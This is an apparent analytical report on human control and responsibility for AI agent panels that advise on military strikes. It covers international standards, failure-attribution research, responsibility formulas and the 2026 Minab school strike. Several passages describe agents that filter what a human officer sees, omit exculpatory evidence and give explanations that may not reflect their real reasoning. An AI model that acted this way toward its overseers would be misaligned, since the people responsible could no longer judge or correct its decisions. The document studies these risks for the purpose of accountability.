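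The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to military AI in general, so it would cover the panel. It implements principles from 2022 which require that human responsibility be clear, that the means of human control be defined for a system's whole life, and that the relevant people understand its outputs. NATO's six principles of 2021 also cover AI generally and include clear human responsibility, explainability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An assessor could fail the warehouse unit under either set of principles if the officer could not tell why the agents approved.

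### The United Nations text of 2026

The most contested wording comes from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text*, contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

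The change of order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for the word to apply to both nouns. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the session, Israel's delegate welcomed the new order because the old one could suggest that a human must control the weapon continuously. The British delegate argued that the controls humans exercise are only part of what an armed force needs to comply with the law. For example, software that blocks strikes on listed schools is a form of control even if no person is watching. Bangladesh's delegate, however, worried that human involvement would become remote or procedural.

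Singapore's delegate raised a practical objection to a proposal that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Air defence may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The objection holds for air defence, but it doesn't justify rushing the decision about the warehouse, because the warehouse will still be there in an hour.

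The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's requirement of human control and judgement but objects that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These omissions affect the tests of information and understanding, and they make the UN text weaker on those points than NATO's principles. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

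It is unclear whether the text would apply to a panel. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that this depends on what the combination can do, so it might cover parts of a loose network of sensors and software. If the panel's verdicts fed a weapon that could also fire without the officer, the whole arrangement might count as an autonomous weapon even if the officer approved every strike. It probably would not count if the verdicts were only displayed on a screen.

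| Standard | Main requirement | Does it cover an advisory panel? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Doubtful |
| UK JSP 936 | Clear responsibility, defined human control and understanding | Yes |
| NATO principles | Clear responsibility, explainability, traceability and a way to switch the system off | Yes |
| UN experts' report, 2026 | Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict | Only if it is part of a system that can fire without an operator |

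The UN text is not yet law. In November 2026, a review conference of the convention gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC said 163 states had supported such negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

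### When agents decide what the officer sees

An officer could have ample time and full power to refuse, and still be relying on an account of the situation that software had put together. Davidovic argues from this that some AI agents, those that combine intelligence or manage a battle, leave no important role for human judgement. The argument begins with four of these agents' abilities.

Such agents interpret ambiguous material and take the initiative, such as by sending a drone for another look or deciding they have enough evidence not to ask a person. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder these as events change. They also draw on memory, so an agent that found the town empty last week might accept weaker evidence that it is empty today, and nobody reading today's file would know it had done so.

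Each of these abilities moves decisions from people to the machine. Davidovic then proposes a minimum standard for human judgement, that it be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why the outcome happened. Being able to stop the strike isn't enough. If agents chose and interpreted the data, the explanation of why this target was hit will mostly concern what the agents did.

Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. The police tell the prosecutor that a suspect was seen near a murder and owns the type of gun used, but leave out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges. Anyone who asks why an innocent person ended up in court will look at what the police left out rather than at the prosecutor's signature.

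One reply is that humans exercised their judgement earlier, when they built and tested the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but thinks that an agent which keeps revising its plan can end up too far from what its developers or commander intended. Another reply is that people can monitor the agents. Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI system, which would also have to interpret what it monitors.

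The argument also seems to count against ordinary staff work. Commanders have always reasoned from material that analysts chose for them, and few people conclude that those commanders exercised no real judgement. However, a commander can question an analyst, who knows what they left out and can share the blame. An AI agent can answer questions too, but its explanation for omitting something may not describe the process that led to the omission.

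Davidovic's argument is strongest when the officer sees only the finished file. If the officer opens the morning's image, notices the washing lines and refuses, that judgement clearly explains why the warehouse is still standing. But the officer still can't see the hundreds of other buildings that the agents considered and dropped, or the drone flights they chose not to order. Looking at the images lets the officer control whether the warehouse is hit, but not why it came up for a decision.

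Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. The alternatives include more demanding testing, a limit on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and safeguards in the controlling software that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. Where people cannot judge the content, relying on their final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from these measures.

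### Setting limits in advance

Several writers reply that people need not exercise control at the moment of the strike. A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* defends control through limits and target parameters that people fix in advance. In the transcript of the UN session, the ICRC's delegate takes a partly similar position, arguing that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over a weapon but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

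A commander could permit a strike only on the warehouse, with one type of bomb, between two and four in the morning, and only if the latest image is less than six hours old. Ordinary code can enforce all of these limits, but not "no excessive civilian harm", because someone or something has to interpret "excessive". If a language model does so, Davidovic's problem arises again.

Whether human approval amounts to control depends heavily on how specific the limits are. At the close of the session in the United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished choosing a particular formation of targets from naming a category and letting the system find its members. A commander who approves a strike on a particular warehouse has chosen the target, but if the order covers "any ammunition store in the district", the machine makes that choice, however carefully the commander drew the district's boundary.

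The ICRC would go further and limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These are less likely to turn out to be civilian than objects that are military only because of how someone uses them. For example, an ordinary warehouse where an armed group stores ammunition stops being a military objective if the group moves out. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack the warehouse, so a human would still have to decide whether to attack it.

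Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a formal record, made in advance, of what an autonomous system may do when events move too quickly for people to follow or so slowly that nobody could stay alert. It resembles an advance care directive in medicine, in which people state while they are well which treatments they want if they later cannot decide. People with the authority to answer for the system would write the control directive with expert help and without time pressure, after working with the system in exercises and simulations. A simulation could slow down a cyber defence system so they could examine each step, or speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks.

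This shifts the emphasis from control to command. A commander gives orders, sets limits and answers for the results without steering every soldier. Investigators could also compare the directive with what the system did. Devitt presents the directive as a method, not a finished legal instrument, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for it to work.

The medical comparison is limited because patients take risks with their own bodies. The families near the warehouse never agreed to the directive, so a commander can't justify harming them by pointing out that someone signed it beforehand. A directive also becomes outdated if displaced people arrive in the town after the commander signs it, because the deliberation behind it didn't account for them. A directive for the warehouse should therefore expire quickly, and any new sign of civilians should cancel it.

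### Advice that is brilliant but unexplained

Simpson raises the different problem of brilliant but unexplained advice. Suppose the panel has been right in 99% of cases and the officer, judging alone, in 85%. The panel approves a strike on what looks to the officer like a bakery, and none of the panel's reasons make sense to the officer. If the figures are right, overruling the panel will usually be a mistake, but following it means killing people for reasons the officer can't state.

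People accept unexplained expertise in other fields. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped. Hospitals learn which patients survive, so a medic might likewise follow a triage ranking that had saved more patients in careful trials. Armed forces seldom get such feedback on their strikes, so the 99% figure would rarely have a sound basis. The officer, unlike the medic, can also decline to act.

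An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A good track record can contribute to that, but it can't replace checking a building that looks like a bakery. Following an unexplained refusal is easier to defend, because an officer needs much less justification for holding fire. A unit could reasonably let the panel's unexplained objections stop a strike while requiring reasons for its approvals. The drawback is that some enemy ammunition will survive because of objections nobody understood.

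### Operators who take the blame

If the officer's approval fails the five tests, the officer may still be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

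Two of Elish's examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At the plant, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. On the flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The operators and pilots made mistakes, but accounts that focus on them can miss how the design misled people or left them unprepared.

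In *Bad, Mad and Cooked*, a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt describes "bad apples" who commit war crimes, "mad" ones who are not capable of responsibility, and good ones whom armed forces "cook" by putting them in situations where nobody could decide well. The officer with 240 verdicts to review is cooked in this sense, and may suffer lasting moral injury from deaths they approved but could not have prevented with any reasonable effort.

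An officer who had the time and the images to judge a strike but never looked can't be excused as a crumple zone. To tell this officer from one who had no real chance to judge, an assessor needs to carry out the tests before a strike and keep the results. Investigators who start afterwards will find the officer's name on the order, but may not be able to establish how many other files were waiting that night.

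Officers also need a way to report that they can't judge a case. The screen could offer "unable to assess" beside "approve" and "refuse", and either that answer or no answer would be a reason to hold fire. If officers chose "unable to assess" forty times in one night, their commander would have written notice that the unit was sending them more verdicts than they could review.

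## Tracing a harm and calculating each participant's share

After a wrongful strike, an inquiry has to work backwards from the deaths to find out what each person and program did. It can do this only if the unit kept the right records. It then needs a way to compare contributions as different as a vote, a misleading file and an officer's consent.

### What to record

An inquiry that has only the agents' verdicts will often be unable to trace a harm to its source. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 multi-agent system failures for which earlier researchers had kept only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell which agent had gone wrong and where. The team then recorded 220 failures in full, including each agent's inputs, settings and use of tools. A language model identified the exact faulty step about 30%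 of the time with the complete records, but only 19% of the time without the inputs.

For the warehouse, the unit would need at least these records:

| Record | What an inquiry could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The file, images and instructions that each agent received | Whether agent 1 ever had a picture of the yard |
| Each agent's verdict and reasons, before and after any discussion | When agent 3 dropped its objection, and what came just before |
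| The versions and settings of the models, tools and voting rule | Whether the unit had tested this panel or an older one |
| Every task or instruction that one agent passed to another | Whether the orchestrating agent told the others to treat a watchman's relatives as guards |
| What the officer's screen displayed, what the officer opened, and when | Whether the officer could see the washing lines before consenting |

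*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes the records needed to repeat a decision from those needed to judge it. Repeating a decision takes the same model and inputs, but judging it also requires finding out whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether a human should have overruled the model. Solozobov's scheme, which comes from fraud detection, therefore records human overrides and hard-to-forge timestamps. These records can't show whether a reviewer thought about a case or merely clicked a button, so an inquiry would still need the results of tests like those in the previous section.

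Some of the records may belong to contractors. One might run the orchestrating agent while another supplies the adjudicators. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures can emerge between different organisations' agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. An armed force should secure access to all the logs when it signs the contracts, since a company that expects a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer them.

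### Finding the agent and the step

A complete record can be too long for anyone to read. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. The mistake that caused the failure typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the room price.

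Researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure since *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set out the task. They usually report agent accuracy, which is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy, which is how often it names the exact step where things went wrong. Agent accuracy is the coarser score because the same agent may act many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

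How well a program can trace a failure to the faulty step depends heavily on whether researchers planted the error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to compare the steps of a failed run and pick out the faulty one. It found the faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors. For natural failures, it found the step in only 27.1% of runs in one collection and 37.5% in another, though in the second collection its top three guesses included the faulty step 78% of the time. The program also did worse on agent systems it had not seen in training, where it found 49.0% of the planted errors, while a rule that always picks the last step found 49.4%.

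*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) includes tests on a system of debating agents, which is the closest match to a panel. Its method examines selected handovers between agents and classifies what the receiving agent did with the information, such as misreading it, passing on an existing error or repairing one. For the debating agents, the method named the right agent 59.2% of the time and the right step 56.6% of the time, but the errors were planted. On the harder of two collections of natural failures, it named the right step 31.0% of the time.

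The best method Zhang and colleagues tested on their long natural failures identified the right role 51.1% of the time and the right step 24.1% of the time. Always blaming the role most often at fault in that type of task would have been right about the role 40.3% of the time. An inquiry could use such a method to decide which parts of a log to read first, but the method's answer would be poor evidence against anyone.

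Stronger models may well do better, since most of these tests used small or older ones. But people also disagree about the right answers. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators studied the same run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3%.

Some disagreements are about what each agent was supposed to do, and reading a log won't resolve them. Suppose the orchestrating agent describes the watchman's relatives as guards, and agent 1 fails to notice although its job includes checking descriptions against the images. Zhang and colleagues' definition places the fault with the orchestrating agent, because it picks out the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues' definition places it with agent 1, because the system could still have recovered until agent 1 missed the mistake. The unit should therefore write down in advance which errors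 it expects each agent to catch.

These methods also look for a single culprit. Guo and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If an action needs two approvals and all three agents wrongly approve it, correcting any one verdict still leaves two approvals. No single verdict then meets the definition, but a tool that has to return one agent will still return one.

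### Rerunning the case

A log shows what happened, but investigators also need to know what would have happened if something had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a transcript what caused a failure and what merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the system to its state just before the disputed step, change one thing in what the agent has been shown, and let it continue.

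For the warehouse, investigators could give agent 1 the original file and a copy with "guards" changed to "relatives". They would run each version many times because a language model's answers vary. If the agent approved 90 times in 100 with "guards" and 20 times with "relatives", the wording accounted for most of the approvals. If it still approved 88 times with "relatives", the wording hardly mattered, even if it looks damning in the log.

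The restored system has to behave like the original, and this is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Nine of the restored states behaved differently from the original run when the failure rate was 5%, and 20 did when it was 20%. Five copies of any one state always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it made all 24 match the original.

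That experiment did not use a language model. When a company hosts the model on its own servers, investigators may be unable to repeat a run exactly and would then have to compare the spread of answers over many runs. They also need the old model, so a unit that replaces its models every few months should keep the retired versions, or secure the right to use them, for as long as an inquiry might need them.

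### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Reruns show how one event depended on another. A structural causal model expresses these dependencies as equations. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives the example of a car that either the driver or an automatic assistant can stop. While the driver is distracted, a sensor detects an obstacle, so the assistant brakes. To test whether the sensor prevented a crash, an investigator changes its value to "no obstacle", leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. Neither the assistant nor the driver brakes, and the car crashes, so the sensor's signal was a cause of the safe outcome.

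Now suppose that a strike on the warehouse needs approval by a majority of the three agents and then the officer's consent. If *A₁*, *A₂* and *A₃* are the agents' votes and *O* is the officer's choice, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the equation is

*strike = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + A₃ ≥ 2 and O = 1; otherwise 0*

After a 3–0 vote, changing one agent's vote would not have stopped the strike, so on the simplest test no agent caused it. Kerkhove and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that also allows joint causes, under which any two of the three approvals together caused the strike. Kerkhove and colleagues show that, roughly, a group caused an outcome if its members could have prevented it while everyone else acted as the model predicts. Counterfactual responsibility is harder to establish, because it requires a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever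 the others did.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this kind of test into a number. To score a participant, find the smallest number of other choices, *k*, that would have to change before the participant's own choice became decisive. Then

*degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)*

The score is 0 if no such changes would make the choice decisive.

After a 3–0 vote, the officer's consent was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the officer scores 1. Each agent's approval would have been decisive if one other agent had refused, so *k* is 1 and each agent scores 1/2. After a 2–1 vote, the officer or either approving agent could have stopped the strike alone, so all three score 1. The dissenter scores 0, because approving could not have prevented the strike.

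These scores are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2.5 after the unanimous vote and 3 after the split one. Oddly, an approving agent's score halves because another agent made the same mistake. In a unanimous panel of nine, each agent would score only 1/5. The score measures how close a participant came to being decisive, and it would be wrong to use it to excuse an agent on the grounds that others made the same mistake.

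The scores also depend on getting the equations right. Suppose reruns show that agent 3 always copies agent 2. If agent 2 had refused, agent 3 would have refused too, so agent 2 scores 1 even after a 3–0 vote. Likewise, the orchestrating agent that wrote the misleading file scores 1 if an accurate file would have led at least two agents to refuse. An inquiry that models only the votes and the officer's consent would miss both the copying and the effect of the file.

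If the officer may ignore the panel, the votes affect the outcome only by influencing the officer. Investigators then need an equation for how this officer responds to advice, and the best evidence for it is the officer's record in earlier cases.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, using what the participant believed before acting. Blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the participant thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed:

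*blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)*

One of their examples is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the officer thought there was a 5% chance that families were in the warehouse. If they were there, the officer's consent would make the officer fully responsible for their deaths. If they weren't, there would be no such deaths, so the officer's blame is 0.05. But if the washing lines were on the screen, a careful officer might have put the chance at 60%, and an inquiry that judges people by what they should have believed would set the blame at 0.6. The officer's degree of responsibility for the deaths is 1 under both estimates.

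The formula does not specify which of those beliefs to use, and it leaves out what the officer hoped to gain. A 5% risk of killing families could be reckless if the warehouse held only a few crates of ammunition, but defensible if destroying it would save a besieged town.

### Dividing a fixed total

If the families receive $600,000 in compensation, an inquiry may want to divide the cost among the participants in shares that add up to the full amount. A common method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

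The calculation treats the three agents and the officer as approving a strike one at a time. A participant's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that participant's approval completes the requirements for the strike. There are 24 possible orders. The officer's approval completes the requirements when at least two agents have already approved, which means the officer comes third or fourth. This happens in 12 of the orders, so the officer's share is 1/2. The three agents split the other half equally, so each gets 1/6. The hypothetical inquiry that gave half the blame to the officer and a sixth to each agent could have used this calculation.

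The calculation uses only the voting rule, so even an agent that voted against the strike gets a one-sixth share. This makes it suitable for comparing rules before anyone votes. For example, if all three agents had to approve, each of the four participants would get a quarter. This would halve the officer's share, even though the officer's powers would not change.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) adapt the method to what the participants actually did. For every possible group, they keep the members' choices as they were and assume that everyone else does their best to prevent the harm. A participant's share depends on how much adding them to a group raises the chance of harm. After a 3–0 vote, this gives the same shares as the rule alone. After a 2–1 vote, the strike is unavoidable only if the officer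 and both approving agents keep to their choices, so each of them gets a third and the dissenter gets nothing.

| Measure | Officer, 3–0 | Each agent, 3–0 | Officer, 2–1 | Each approving agent, 2–1 | Dissenter, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share from the rule alone | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley share from the actual votes | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

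Chockler and Halpern's method scores each participant separately, so one participant's full responsibility does not reduce another's. This suits an inquiry into who could have stopped the strike and which parts of the process to fix. The Shapley method divides a fixed total among the participants, so it suits splitting a cost.

Neither is a good guide to how much blame the officer deserves. When Shapley shares are calculated from the actual votes, the officer's share falls from a half to a third if one agent objects. The drop makes sense as a measure of contribution, because the strike then depended on both of the other agents. But the officer's blame should rise, because an objection gives the officer more warning than a unanimous vote does.

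### Chance and sequences of acts

Mu and Najib's version also handles chance. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The chance of a crash therefore depends on what each does:

- **Neither brakes:** 1
- **Only the second brakes:** 0.6
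- **Only the first brakes:** 0.2
- **Both brake:** 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 to the risk if the second car brakes (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it doesn't (1 − 0.2). The first car's share is the average of these, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because the other 0.12 is the risk that remains even if both cars brake.

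Under the same method, a participant who approves late can receive a smaller share. Suppose the panel counts as one party and its refusal always prevents the strike, but the officer gets the file so late that an order to stop reaches the aircraft only half the time. If both approve, the panel's share is 0.75 and the officer's is 0.25.

Mu and Najib also allow for several rounds, with everyone choosing again as the situation changes. They assume each choice depends only on the current situation, not on how it came about. An inquiry would therefore have to include an agent's memory of finding the town empty last week in the description of the current situation if it wanted to model that agent.

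Shapley shares can also create bad incentives when decisions come in sequence. In 2021, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic showed that these shares do not always reward an agent for performing better. Another standard measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame. The researchers proposed a method that avoids both faults but leaves some blame unassigned.

Another approach measures how far one party's act limits what another can do. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. The measure is the fraction of the pedestrian's collision-free movements that the robot removes, compared with what would have remained if it had moved as expected. The formula applies to moving bodies, but the idea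 could extend to a panel. For example, an orchestrating agent that delivers its file two minutes before the deadline may leave the officer time to refuse but not to order another drone flight.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They set four conditions for an acceptable one:

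- **Attributability:** only participants who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome given what that participant did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a doctor reviews the recommended treatment, and the doctor's findings go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent in such a loop has a score, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score of any AI agent in these loops, and let |*C*| be the number of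 participants in the smallest loop. According to the theorem, the four conditions cannot all hold if

*Λ > 1 − 1/|C|*

The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so attributability gives everyone else a share of zero.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member has to predict an AI agent that is partly unpredictable. This limits the probability in the foreseeability condition, and so each member's share, to 1 − Λ.
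3. The shares therefore add up to at most |*C*| × (1 − Λ). Above the threshold this is less than 1, which violates completeness.

With three members, the threshold for Λ is 2/3. If Λ is 0.7, no member's share can be larger than 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits cannot fix this unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

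The theorem relies on three assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a blend of what a human would want and what the agent would do independently, although the theorem still holds if there are small departures from this. Participants must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they have some influence on it. The feedback around a loop must settle into a single stable result. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

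The theorem does not apply to a panel that reports to an officer and then stops, because there is no loop. There is a loop if the officer questions an agent and the agent revises its verdict. With one officer and one agent, the threshold is 1/2, so the agent would have to act more than half the time in ways the officer would not approve. A unit would probably withdraw such an agent long before calculating its score.

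The other votes are a further obstacle. Even if the officer questions only agent 1, agents 2 and 3 still affect whether the strike goes ahead, so they can also have a share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply, in effect, that every loop produces some outcome that outsiders cannot affect, because changing an outsider's action does not change the equations inside the loop. But changing that action can change the values that go into the equations, as when agent 2's vote changes the officer's mind.

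The limit on foresight is also doubtful. If a strike follows in 95% of cases whatever agent 1 does, everyone can foresee it with 95% confidence, even if agent 1 is completely unpredictable.

The foreseeability condition can conflict with completeness even when no AI is involved. In the earlier example, a surgeon's operation kills one patient in five. If the surgeon works alone and the patient dies, completeness requires the surgeon's share to be 1, but foreseeability limits it to 1/5. The conditions conflict because they treat a share of responsibility and a chance of harm as the same kind of quantity. Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the probabilities in the foreseeability condition add up to at least 1, which is false in the surgeon's case.

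The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that nobody can answer for a panel's decisions. The same work makes the more useful point that, in a loop, the participants' separate effects may not add up to the whole effect. If an officer and an agent exchange six messages and each adjusts to the other, investigators may find no sensible way to separate their contributions. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups accountable in such cases, but leave the method for later work.

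### The share that falls on machines

All these calculations depend on who is listed as a participant. Suppose the pilot could also have refused to carry out the strike. Adding the pilot to the Shapley calculation for the voting rule cuts the officer's share from 50% to 35%, gives the pilot 35%, and leaves each agent with 10%, even though nobody acted differently. The officer's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure stays at 1. A lawyer defending the officer would have good reason to prefer Shapley shares and a long list of participants, so an inquiry should decide whom to list, and explain why, before anyone calculates responsibility.

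The numbers also measure only causal responsibility. George and colleagues note that causal responsibility can be a prerequisite for blame or liability, but the pilot's 35% share does not show that the pilot is blameworthy or liable.

If the calculation includes only the officer and the three agents, the Shapley shares assign $300,000 of the $600,000 to the agents, which own nothing and probably cannot deserve blame. Charging that half to the developer or the defence ministry may be fairer than adding it to the officer's share, but the justification would have to rest on what each of them owed the victims, which the calculation leaves out.

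## Holding commanders, developers and states to account

An inquiry cannot tell from a party's causal share whether that party should stand trial or pay the families, because that depends on what the party owed the victims. The law offers four main routes. A court can convict individuals for their own part in an attack, or commanders for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. A state can owe reparation for what its forces did. Victims can also try to sue the companies that supplied the software.

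The US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a good test of these routes because it involved AI software, an outdated file and many people who each handled part of the decision. However, no public account mentions a panel of adjudicator agents.

### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds. The most detailed account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who said that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

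The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that by 2017 a wall separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when planners drew up the targets for the first day.

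A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence of military use and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that the mission thought the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. President Trump had earlier suggested Iran was to blame, and said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

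The accounts also differ on why the building was a target. The UN mission says US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg stressed the old classification. Both may be true, but failing to confirm that the commander was there is a different mistake from failing to notice that the building was a school.

Nobody has published a final independent count of the dead. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist who pointed out that every figure came from the Iranian authorities. The highest later figure comes from Iranian state media, including Press TV, whose count appears in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

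| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian officials, in The Straits Times | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, in Gulf News | 168 | Most of the dead |
| Press TV, in Sputnik | 168 | 123, aged 7 to 12 |
| Iranian claims in March, in Fox News | 168 to 180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |

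The UN mission attributes at least 178 deaths to this strike and another on a sports complex in Lamerd together. If 22 people died in Lamerd, as Gulf News reports, that leaves at least 156 in Minab, which matches the prosecutor's figure. The legal questions are the same whichever total is correct, but a compensation scheme would need a reliable list of names.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a review of the intelligence. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The officials who spoke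 to Bloomberg said that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a further Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the elections on 3 November. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

### Maven and the companies behind it

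Palantir's Maven platform combines more than 150 sources of data. Before the attack on Iran, it helped staff do much of the work on target lists in several minutes rather than the hours it once took. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day.

Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was old, and that users ignored the warnings. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared somewhere other than Maven, but only the unpublished findings could show whether they did.

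Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies.

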